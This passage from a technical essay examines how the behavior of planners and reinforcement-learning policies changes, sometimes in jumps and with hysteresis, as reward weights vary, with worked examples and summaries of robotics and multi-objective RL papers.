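A planner can also start every search from the same guess u₀, a cold start. If it climbs in very small steps, it reaches the peak on its own side of the dip. If u₀ lies between −0.58 and 0.58, the planner switches sides at w = 4u₀³ − 4u₀, the weight that puts the dip exactly at u₀. With u₀ = −0.5, it switches at w = 1.5, where going right earns almost three units more than going left. If u₀ is further out, the planner stays on the side where it started until the peak there disappears.

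Larger steps can carry the planner over the dip. At w = 0 and u₀ = 2, which is to the right of both peaks, the gradient is −24. A planner whose steps are 0.1 times the gradient lands at −0.4 and then climbs to the peak at −1.

| Planner | Switches at, w rising | Switches at, w falling |
|---|---|---|
| Global optimizer | 0 | 0 |
| Warm start | 1.54 | −1.54 |
| Cold start at −0.5, very small steps | 1.50 | 1.50 |
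| Cold start at 0.2, very small steps | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Cold start at 2, very small steps | −1.54 | −1.54 |
| Cold start at 2, steps of 0.1 times the gradient | 1.07 | 1.07 |

A cold-started planner has no hysteresis, but it switches near w = 0 only for some starting guesses. Which weights produce "left" and which produce "right" therefore depends on both the reward and the solver, including the solver's step size. Gradient-based training of a policy depends on its starting point in a similar way.

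The regions in these maps need not be cones. Suppose the reward has weight 1 on −(u² − 1)² and weight 0 on u. A planner that starts at u = 2 and takes steps of 0.1 times the gradient ends on the left. If the designer multiplies both weights by 0.1, the ranking of actions stays the same, but the first step now lands at 1.76 and the planner ends on the right. With very small steps, or with warm starts that follow an optimum closely, the length of the weight vector does not matter. The boundaries then consist of rays from the origin, although they can curve, as the fold boundary does.

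Some controllers act before their search is finished. In slides on *Nonlinear Parametric Optimization*, Diehl describes a form of model predictive control that performs only one solver iteration for each new planning problem. Suppose a controller moves by 0.1 times the gradient each cycle, and w rises from 1.5 to 1.6, just past the fold. The action takes 35 cycles to cross u = 0 and about five more to settle near 1.16. Better solvers would be faster, but the example shows that an unfinished search can turn a jump into a gradual change over time. In the meantime, the controller carries out actions that are not locally optimal, including one close to u = 0.

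### Planning a path in every class

Starting one search in each homotopy class makes the result depend less on any single guess. *Non-Gaussian SLAP* (Rafieisakhaei, Chakravorty and Kumar, 2016) does this for robots with uncertain positions among fixed obstacles and compares the costs of the resulting plans. *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments* (De Groot, Ferranti and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to moving pedestrians.

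The planner first samples random positions and times to find up to four rough trajectories that pass the pedestrians in different ways. Separate local optimizers then refine these trajectories in parallel, using the same cost function. Extra constraints keep each trajectory on its original side of every pedestrian.

De Groot and colleagues show why the constraints are necessary by varying the weight on following a reference path. A robot has to pass a fixed obstacle, and the path runs to one side of it. Without the constraints, two searches that start on different sides of the obstacle produce different plans when the weight is 0.01. At a weight of 0.3, they produce the same plan, because the last point of a plan is free to move around the obstacle. With the constraints, the searches produce different plans at both weights.

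If the robot always carried out the lowest-cost plan, it would switch sides at the point where the costs of the two sides are equal, like a global optimizer restricted to the classes that the planner has found. De Groot and colleagues warn that frequent switching can cause collisions even when every chosen plan has the lowest cost at that moment. Errors in measuring and predicting the pedestrians' movements make the costs fluctuate, so a robot may keep abandoning one maneuver for another without completing either.

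They therefore multiply the cost of the plan in the previously chosen class by a factor c before comparing plans. With c = 0.75, the robot changes class only if the new plan costs less than three quarters as much as the old one. This rule deliberately introduces hysteresis. If the left route costs 10 + 4w and the right route costs 14 + 2w, a traveller on the left stays there until w rises to 6.5, and one on the right stays there until w falls to 0.2. Because the rule compares ratios, costs that both routes share also affect the thresholds. Adding 10 to each route would raise the first threshold to 9, and a traveller on the right would never return to the left for any positive w.

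In simulations with 12 pedestrians, de Groot and colleagues varied c from 0 to 1. At c = 0, where the robot keeps its class as long as a plan in that class exists, trips took longer. At c = 1, where it has no preference for the previous class, the optimizers more often failed to find a feasible plan.

They also compared planners over 200 simulated trips through a corridor with 12 pedestrians. A single local optimizer took 14.0 seconds on average and avoided collisions in 90% of trips. The parallel planner did no better, at 14.1 seconds and 90%. Adding an unconstrained local optimizer to the parallel ones improved the results to 13.6 seconds and 93%, probably because it sometimes found a path through the crowd that the sampling had missed.

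In a test with 50 pedestrians, the average cost of the executed plans was 2.25 for the single optimizer, 1.60 for the parallel planner and 1.05 for the combination. All three minimized the same cost function, so the gap shows how much return a local optimizer can lose by staying near one starting guess.

The planner still does not guarantee a global optimum. With M obstacles there can be 2^M classes of paths, even excluding paths that wind around an obstacle, and a single class can contain several local optima. Apart from the example with the path-following weight, the experiments kept the reward weights fixed, so they do not show how often the robot would switch to the other side of an obstacle as a designer tuned the weights.

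### Learning from locally optimal demonstrations

Local smoothness also makes it possible to infer weights from behavior that is only locally optimal. In *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, Levine and Koltun (2012) mention a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but chooses a poor route. A method that assumes global optimality would look for a reward that makes the poor route optimal.

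Levine and Koltun start from the maximum-entropy model, whose partition function becomes intractable to compute when a plan has many dimensions. They therefore replace the return around the demonstration with a quadratic approximation, for which the integral has an exact formula. If g is the gradient of the return at the demonstration and H the matrix of second derivatives, the log probability becomes

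½gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (n/2) log 2π.

The first term is zero if the demonstration is exactly at a peak and negative otherwise. The second increases with how sharply the return curves downward. The method selects weights that place a sharp peak at the demonstration and does not account for the return anywhere else.

In the double-peak example, the local method and the exact maximum-entropy method can infer opposite preferences from the same action. Suppose a demonstrator chooses u = −0.9. The gradient there is w − 0.684 and the second derivative does not depend on w, so the local method estimates w = 0.684. This is a preference for the right, even though the agent went left, because the action lies slightly to the right of −1. The exact method finds the weight at which the average action is −0.9. At τ = 0.1 this is w ≈ −0.15, a preference for the left. The local estimate is correct if the demonstrator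 improved a guess on the left, and the exact estimate is correct if the demonstrator weighed both sides.

At a fold, the determinant |−H| falls to zero, so the log probability goes to minus infinity. Past the fold, where the demonstration lies in a dip in the return, the formula may be undefined. During learning, Levine and Koltun avoid this by adding an artificial feature that curves the return downward everywhere, then gradually reducing its weight to zero.

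They tested the method on a simulated navigation task, using examples optimized from random starting guesses. They scored each learned reward by the globally optimal paths it produced. With enough examples, their method recovered the correct behavior. The maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues did not, no matter how many locally optimal examples it received. Part of its error, however, came from dividing the continuous space into a grid.

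Levine and Koltun also learned rewards from people imitating different driving styles in a simulator. The average speed under the learned reward was within 1 km/h of the human speed for an aggressive driver and an evasive one, but 18 km/h below it for a tailgater. They acknowledge that their method extracts less information than others when the demonstrations are globally optimal.

The later *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019) samples whole control sequences by adding noise to gradient steps, so it does not rely on a quadratic approximation. A variant replaces sampling with optimization, so its result may again depend on which optimum the search finds.

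### Differentiating through a planner

A designer who knows how a robot should move can also learn the weights by running the planner, measuring the error in its plan, and adjusting the weights using the derivative dξ/dw = −H⁻¹Jᵀ. This formula is exact for a non-degenerate optimum, but it describes only how the plan changes along the planner's current branch of local optima.

In the double-peak example, raising w from −2 to 2 moves the globally optimal action u from −1.19 to 1.19, a change of 2.38. Integrating du/dw over this range gives only 0.38, because the derivative leaves out the jump of 2 at w = 0. The derivative is about 1/8 on both sides of the jump, so its value gives no sign that the jump is there.

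A warm-started planner's derivative grows without bound as the planner approaches a fold, which gives some warning of a jump, but the derivative can't be used to predict where the action will end up. Suppose the designer wants u = −0.3, which is not a local optimum for any w, and adjusts w by small gradient steps to reduce (u + 0.3)². Starting on the left at w = 0, the steps raise w, and the action moves closer to −0.3 until it reaches −0.58 at the fold. It then jumps to 1.15, raising the squared error from 0.08 to 2.1. From there the steps lower w until the planner jumps back to the left at w = −1.54. Training continues around this hysteresis loop indefinitely, even though every derivative it uses is correct.

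## Policies learned with function approximation

A planner computes a new plan for every weight vector. In reinforcement learning, the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters. Researchers call this function approximation because the network can represent only some of the possible policies and may only approximate the best one.

A designer who wants policies for many weight vectors can train one network that takes the weights as an extra input, or a separate network for each weight vector. Either way, the network may be unable to represent the optimal policy, and training may not find the best policy the network can represent. Either error can add jumps to the map from weights to behavior, or hide jumps that would occur with optimal policies.

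### One network for all weights

Standard neural networks are continuous functions of their inputs, so the output of a network that takes the reward weights as input cannot jump as they change. In the earlier example, where an agent picks a number u and earns −(u² − 1)² + wu, the best action jumps from −1 to 1 at w = 0. A network whose output changes by at most L per unit of w can only move between these actions over a range of w at least 2/L wide. Within that range, it outputs actions in the dip between the two reward peaks.

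The blur does little harm if the network outputs action probabilities instead of a single action. Suppose the probability that the network sends the traveller left falls linearly from 1 at w = 1.9 to 0 at w = 2.1. The traveller then loses at most 0.025 in expected return at any weight, because the two routes are nearly equally good between those weights.

Tang and Hauser (2018), in *Discontinuity-Sensitive Optimal Control Learning by Mixture of Experts*, measured how much jumps in the optimal trajectory degrade a network that outputs whole trajectories. They varied starting states and obstacles instead of reward weights, but the jumps have the same cause, a change in which locally optimal trajectory is best. In their first task, a motor with limited torque swings a pendulum upright while minimizing a combination of time and energy. The pendulum can end upright at angles that differ by full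 turns, and the best final angle changes abruptly with the starting state.

Near these changes, a single network predicted a final angle between two upright positions. Tang and Hauser compared it with a mixture of experts, in which a classifier picks one of several smaller networks to make the prediction. They first sorted the optimal trajectories into groups by final angle and trained one small network on each group. They then simulated 1,000 swings, using a feedback controller to follow each predicted trajectory:

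| Model | Prediction error | Successful swings |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.046 | 717 |
| Mixture, all parts trained together from random parameters | 0.035 | 829 |
| Mixture, trained on groups by final angle | 0.030 | 998 |
| The same mixture, all parts then retrained together (three versions) | 0.026–0.028 | 896–969 |

Retraining lowered the prediction error but caused more failures. The classifier sometimes picks the wrong group near a jump, and retraining compensates by moving each small network's predictions towards the other group. If a network should output −1 but 10% of its training examples have a target of 1, the output with the lowest squared error is −0.8. Without retraining, a wrong pick still produces a trajectory that ends upright, and its cost is only slightly higher because the two groups have nearly equal costs near the jump.

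In a parking task for a simulated car, the single network succeeded in 6,729 of 10,000 trials and the mixture in 9,975. For a quadcopter flying to a goal without obstacles, both succeeded every time. When Tang and Hauser put a ball of radius 1 to 5 in the way, the single network's paths cut into it to an average maximum depth of 0.315, compared with 0.043 for the mixture. In one example, a small change in the starting height moved the best path from above the ball to below it, and the single network predicted a path through the ball. The mixture can avoid this because its classifier selects one component, so its output can change abruptly.

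A single network did much better in Sprague, Izzo and Ögren's *Learning Dynamic-Objective Policies from a Class of Optimal Trajectories* (2019). The network took as inputs the current state and α, a number between 0 and 1 that shifts the cost from control effort to travel time, and it output the control. The two tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart and flying a spacecraft from Earth to the orbit of Mars.

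To produce training data, Sprague and colleagues solved each problem at one value of α, then changed α slightly and started the next search from the previous solution. This gave 945 trajectories for the pole and 5,525 for the spacecraft. They tested four network sizes at 11 values of α from a standard starting state. On average, the networks' trajectories were 1.9% to 2.6% from optimal for the pole and 0.5% to 1.6% for the spacecraft. The largest gap was 8.4%, for the smallest network when only effort counted.

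The two studies prepared their data differently, which probably explains much of the contrast. Tang and Hauser kept the best of several local solutions for each problem, so their data contained the jumps in the global optimum. Sprague and colleagues followed one branch of local optima, which moves continuously with α until it reaches a fold. A network can learn such a branch accurately, but the branch may stop being globally optimal, and the data would not show it.

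### Separate policies along the trade-off curve

When a policy is trained separately for each weight vector, the map can jump, but it may jump in the wrong places. Suppose a designer trains the agent with two peaks from scratch at each w, using small gradient steps from a starting action drawn from a standard normal distribution. A run ends on the right if it starts to the right of the dip. At w = 0, 50% of runs do so, rising to 61% at w = 1 and 69% at w = 1.5, although going right is better for every positive w. Beyond w = 1.54, every run ends on the right. A plot with one run per weight would show the agent switching sides at random over a range where the exact optimum switches only once. The average over many runs would change gradually, apart from jumps at w = −1.54 and w = 1.54.

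Xu, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Robot Control*, looked for structure in many policies trained under different weights. They built seven simulated tasks, six with two objectives and one with three. In most, a robot trades speed against energy use. Their algorithm first trains several randomly initialized networks with PPO, each under a different weight vector. It then repeatedly predicts which policies would improve most under which weights, trains those further, and keeps every policy that no other policy beats on all objectives.

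For a two-legged walking robot, the surviving policies fell into four families of network parameters. Each family covered a continuous stretch of the trade-off curve, and the families produced different gaits. Within a family, Xu and colleagues could average the parameters of neighboring networks to reach a desired trade-off, with errors below 1% on most tasks. Moving between families required what they call a "hard switch". They concluded that no single continuous family of policies represents the trade-off curve well.

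The different gaits support this conclusion, but the distances between network parameters are weaker evidence. Xu and colleagues plotted the networks in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbors together. They chose it because it separated the families more clearly than the alternatives they tried. They then applied k-means, which divides any set of points into as many groups as the user requests.

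Two networks can also have very different parameters and behave identically. For example, let r(x) be x for positive x and 0 otherwise. A network with two hidden units can compute r(x) − r(−x), which equals x. Swapping the two units changes the parameters but not the output. Averaging the original and swapped parameters gives all zeros, so the averaged network always outputs 0. Networks trained from different random parameters may therefore look like separate families even when their behavior is similar.

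Four years later, Shu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control*, reached the opposite conclusion on the same seven tasks. They trained a hypernetwork, which takes the reward weights as input and outputs the parameters of a policy network. The walking robot's policy has 11,150 parameters, but the hypernetwork can vary them in only ten directions. All policies start from the same policy, already improved by training under equal weights, so they do not begin in different arrangements as randomly initialized networks do.

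The comparison used hypervolume, the size of the region of objective values that the policies match or beat. The hypernetwork had the highest average hypervolume over nine runs on four of the seven tasks. On the walking robot, it averaged 5.37 million (standard deviation 0.35 million), compared with 4.41 million (0.74 million) for the algorithm of Xu and colleagues. It did slightly worse than their algorithm on a simulated humanoid. On a four-legged robot, it did better even when its policies could vary in only one direction.

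The policies formed a single curve in parameter space, but this was almost guaranteed because a hypernetwork is continuous in the reward weights. The scores are better evidence, because they show that one continuous family can match or beat separately trained policies on most of these tasks. This weakens the claim that the trade-off curve requires disjoint families. The scores don't show that the true optima form one family, because those optima are unknown.

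HalfCheetah, in which a running robot trades speed against energy, was the hypernetwork's worst task and is the most informative about jumps. The hypernetwork came last of the three algorithms on it. Many different weight vectors produced policies in the same corner of the trade-off curve, while two similar weight vectors produced clearly different policies. Shu and colleagues explain that a weighted sum cannot find solutions on flat or concave parts of the curve. The pattern of cells and walls thus appears again in a task with continuous states and actions, although the network, being continuous, can only represent a jump as a steep slope.

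The third algorithm in their comparison used one policy network that took the reward weights as an input. It scored highest on two tasks, including HalfCheetah, but did badly on the humanoid and on two versions of a hopping robot. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes poor results with conflicting objectives to using a single network for all reward weights. Shu and colleagues' comparison cannot settle this, because the single network trained for 10 million steps on every task, while the hypernetwork trained for up to 120 million.

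For language models, *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) finds that one policy, given preferences in its prompt, achieves trade-offs comparable to those of policies trained separately for each preference. Comparing trade-off curves shows which results a method can reach, but not how much behavior changes when a reward weight changes slightly. Two methods can reach the same curve even if one moves along it evenly and the other crosses most of it within a narrow range of reward weights. A more direct test would keep the network fixed, change the reward weights in small steps and record the actions.

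*Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026) also proves that if two neighboring policies on the trade-off curve differ in k states, they are connected by a sequence of policies that are also on the curve, each differing from the one before it in one state. The paper concludes that the curve cannot consist entirely of policies with disjoint behavior.

This result does not prevent jumps. At the wall between two neighboring policies, both are optimal, and so is any policy that follows one or the other in each state where they differ. As the weights cross the wall, a hard-optimal agent can therefore change its action in all k of those states at once. Even a change in one state can have a large effect, since the traveller's two routes differ only in the choice at the fork.

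### Policies that the network cannot represent

Restricting the set of policies can make behavior jump where it would change gradually under the full set. For example, suppose travellers start at random positions x between 0 and 1, and each stops going left when the reward weight w passes 1.5 + x. The share who go left then falls gradually as w rises. But if the network does not receive x and outputs a single route, all travellers switch together at w = 2.

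At w = 2, the policy that uses x sends half of the travellers along each route. Its expected length is 11.75 and its expected risk is 3, so its return is −17.75. The restricted policy earns −18 on either route. Removing x from the network's inputs removes every point on the curved boundary except its two ends, so the policy that maximizes the weighted sum can only jump from one end to the other as w changes.

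Restricting the policies can also make part of the achievable set's boundary curve inwards. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum of rewards never chooses a point on that part, because a point to one side or the other always scores higher. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this in *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that picks a single number and receives two rewards. When the trade-off curve bent inwards, training on the weighted sum found only the ends of the curve, whatever the weights.

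The rewards exp(−(u − 1)²) and exp(−(u + 1)²) have this shape. At u = 0, the agent receives 0.37 of each. A coin flip between u = −1 and u = 1 earns 0.51 of each on average, so the agent can fill the dent by randomizing between two separate actions. A policy that draws its action from one bell curve cannot do this, and the best bell curve centered on 0 earns only 0.43 of each reward. Lu and colleagues' proof that the achievable set is convex assumes that the agent may use any stationary policy, so it does not apply to a policy limited to one bell curve.

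Abdolmaleki and colleagues propose a method that can reach points inside the dent. It computes an improved policy for each reward separately, then fits one policy to a weighted mixture of these policies. In the same experiment, it found solutions along the whole curve. The method can therefore produce intermediate behavior, but with a lower return than a coin flip between the solutions at the two ends.

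Abdolmaleki and colleagues also trained policies on a fixed dataset, with the trade-off α as an input. The two objectives were return and staying close to the behavior in the data. With the new method, a single policy did about as well as separate policies for each α, and sometimes better. With the weighted sum, conditioning on α worked poorly. They suggest this is because α then controls both the trade-off and the scale of the returns. In their formula for the weighted sum, α/(1 − α) acts as a temperature. Lowering α from 0.10 to 0.05 more than halves the temperature, from 0.11 to 0.05, so a small decrease in α makes the policy much more sensitive to differences in return.

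### Fitting one bell curve to two peaks

A restricted policy can also undo the smoothing from entropy. For the agent with two peaks, the maximum-entropy policy is the Boltzmann density p(u) ∝ exp(return/τ), and the probability it puts on the right grows smoothly with w. But many continuous-control algorithms, including SAC, usually draw actions from a single bell curve.

SAC fits its policy q to the Boltzmann density by minimizing the reverse KL divergence, the average of log(q/p) over actions drawn from q. Substituting the formula for p gives

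KL(q‖p) = log Z − (expected return under q + τ × entropy of q)/τ,

where Z does not depend on q. Minimizing the reverse KL divergence is therefore the same as maximizing return plus τ times entropy among bell curves. If the curve has center m and standard deviation σ, the quantity to maximize is, apart from a constant,

−m⁴ + (2 − 6σ²)m² + wm − 3σ⁴ + 2σ² + τ log σ.

At τ = 0.1 and w = 0, two bell curves are equally good, centered on −0.98 and 0.98, both with a standard deviation of 0.11. A curve wide enough to cover both peaks scores lower, because it would often draw actions from the dip. The best bell curve therefore covers only one peak and jumps to the other at w = 0:

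| w | Boltzmann policy, share on the right | Boltzmann policy, mean action | Best bell curve, center |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.27 | −0.45 | −0.99 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.98 or 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.01 |

The bell-curve policy's action distribution and feature expectations jump here, even though the agent randomizes and its objective includes entropy. The general proof of smoothness under entropy regularization assumes that the agent can choose any distribution. When the agent is restricted to distributions of one shape, two of them can tie for the best score, and the agent cannot choose the mixture of the two that would score higher.

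A higher temperature eventually removes the jump. Choosing the best σ for each m leads to the condition

w = 2m(√((1 − 3m²)² + 3τ) − 1 − m²).

The center moves continuously with w only if the right-hand side rises with m everywhere. At m² = 1/3 its slope is 2√(3τ) − 4, which is negative for τ below 4/3, so at each of these temperatures the best bell curve jumps at some weight. There are no jumps when τ is 4/3 or higher. But at τ = 4/3 and w = 0, the curve is so wide that its average return is −0.79, compared with 0 at the peaks and −1 at the bottom of the dip.

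The designer can instead minimize the forward KL divergence, which averages log(p/q) over actions drawn from the Boltzmann density. Abdolmaleki and colleagues use this divergence to fit a policy to their mixture. The best bell curve has the same mean and variance as the Boltzmann density, so it changes smoothly with w. At τ = 0.1 and w = 0, however, it is centered on the dip and has a standard deviation of 0.99. Its average return is about −1.9, compared with −0.05 for the Boltzmann density.

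Diffusion and flow policies avoid this choice because they can represent both peaks. They turn random noise into an action through a series of learned steps. If such a policy matched the Boltzmann density exactly, its share of actions on the right would change gradually with w.

If a designer reused the same draw of noise at every weight, the action would still change so fast that it would seem to jump. A flow policy's steps are not random, and when the action is a single number, they preserve the order of the draws, so a higher draw always leads to a higher action. The median draw therefore leads to the median action, which moves from the left peak to the right one as w passes 0. The Boltzmann density is so low in the dip between the peaks that this action crosses u = 0 at a rate of about 60,000 per unit of w.

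### What entropy does to the training landscape

Entropy also affects whether training finds the best policy. Suppose a policy draws its action from a bell curve with a fixed standard deviation σ, and training adjusts only the center m. The expected return is

−m⁴ + (2 − 6σ²)m² + wm,

apart from a constant. This has the same form as the return with two adjustable weights, −u⁴ + bu² + wu, where b is now 2 − 6σ². A wider curve averages the return over more actions, which fills in the dip and brings the two peaks closer together.

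| σ | Range of w with two local optima |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.54 to 1.54 |
| 0.3 | −0.96 to 0.96 |
| 0.5 | −0.19 to 0.19 |
| 0.58 or more | none |

With τ = 0.1, if training also adjusts σ, a policy on the left remains a local optimum until w reaches 1.08. A designer who raises w slowly and continues training from the previous policy would see it switch at that value. Without entropy it would switch at 1.54, so entropy reduces hysteresis but does not eliminate it.

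The designer can also start each run with a wide curve and narrow it gradually. At σ = 0.6 there is only one optimum, and it lies on the right for any positive w and on the left for any negative w. As σ shrinks, the center follows that optimum to the correct peak. Training then finds the global optimum at every weight except 0, and the final policy jumps at w = 0, as exact optimization requires. So randomness during training can make the search more reliable without making the final map any smoother. (The method also depends on the symmetry of this example, because a wide curve generally favors broad peaks over high, narrow ones.)

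### When training is guaranteed to reach the smooth optimum

Gradient-based training provably reaches the maximum-entropy optimum under certain conditions. Mei and colleagues (2020) showed that, with finitely many states and actions and a separate parameter for each state-action pair, the gap to the optimum shrinks like 1/t over training time t without entropy regularization and like exp(−Ct) with it. *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) extends the exponential rate to continuous states and actions.

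They study policies of the form

π(a|s) ∝ exp(θ · g(s, a)),

where g is a fixed list of features and training adjusts θ. Their proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. It also needs the features to be rich enough that, for every policy, the soft action values are a weighted sum of the features plus a term that depends only on the state.

A further condition keeps θ from growing without limit during training. In one version, the set of actions that maximize any weighted sum of the features (with weights not all zero) must have probability zero under a reference policy. The KL divergence from the reference policy then grows without bound as θ does, so the entropy term keeps θ bounded. Chen and colleagues show that some common features fail a closely related condition. With four triangular "hat" functions on an interval, a weighted sum can be flat at its maximum over a third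 of the interval. As θ grows in the direction of those weights, the divergence approaches log 3 instead of growing without bound.

In the two-peak example, the policy is a bell curve, which has this form with features u and u². The return contains u⁴, so these features are not rich enough and training can end on the wrong peak. If the designer restricts u to the interval from −2 to 2 and adds u⁴ as a third feature, the policy can represent the Boltzmann density exactly. The theorem then guarantees that training reaches this density from any starting point, for any w. The theorem does not cover neural networks that learn their features during training.

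Even where the guarantee holds, the constant C depends on the starting policy and can be extremely small. Suppose the traveller's policy has one parameter θ, the logarithm of the odds of going right, and p is the chance of going right. Under exact gradient training, θ changes at the rate

p(1 − p)(2w − 4 − τθ).

At τ = 0.1, training at w = 1 gives θ = −20, so the traveller goes right about twice in a billion trips. If the designer then changes w to 3 and continues training, θ at first rises by only 8 × 10⁻⁹ per unit of time. Reaching even odds takes about 120 million units of time, or roughly as many updates with a step size of 1. At τ = 1, reaching even odds after the same change in w takes less than four units of time.

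The objective in this example has a single optimum, with no other local optima, and that optimum depends smoothly on w. Yet if training stopped after a million updates, the traveller would still be going left at w = 3, whereas a policy trained at w = 3 starting with equal probabilities for the two routes would favor the right route from the first update.
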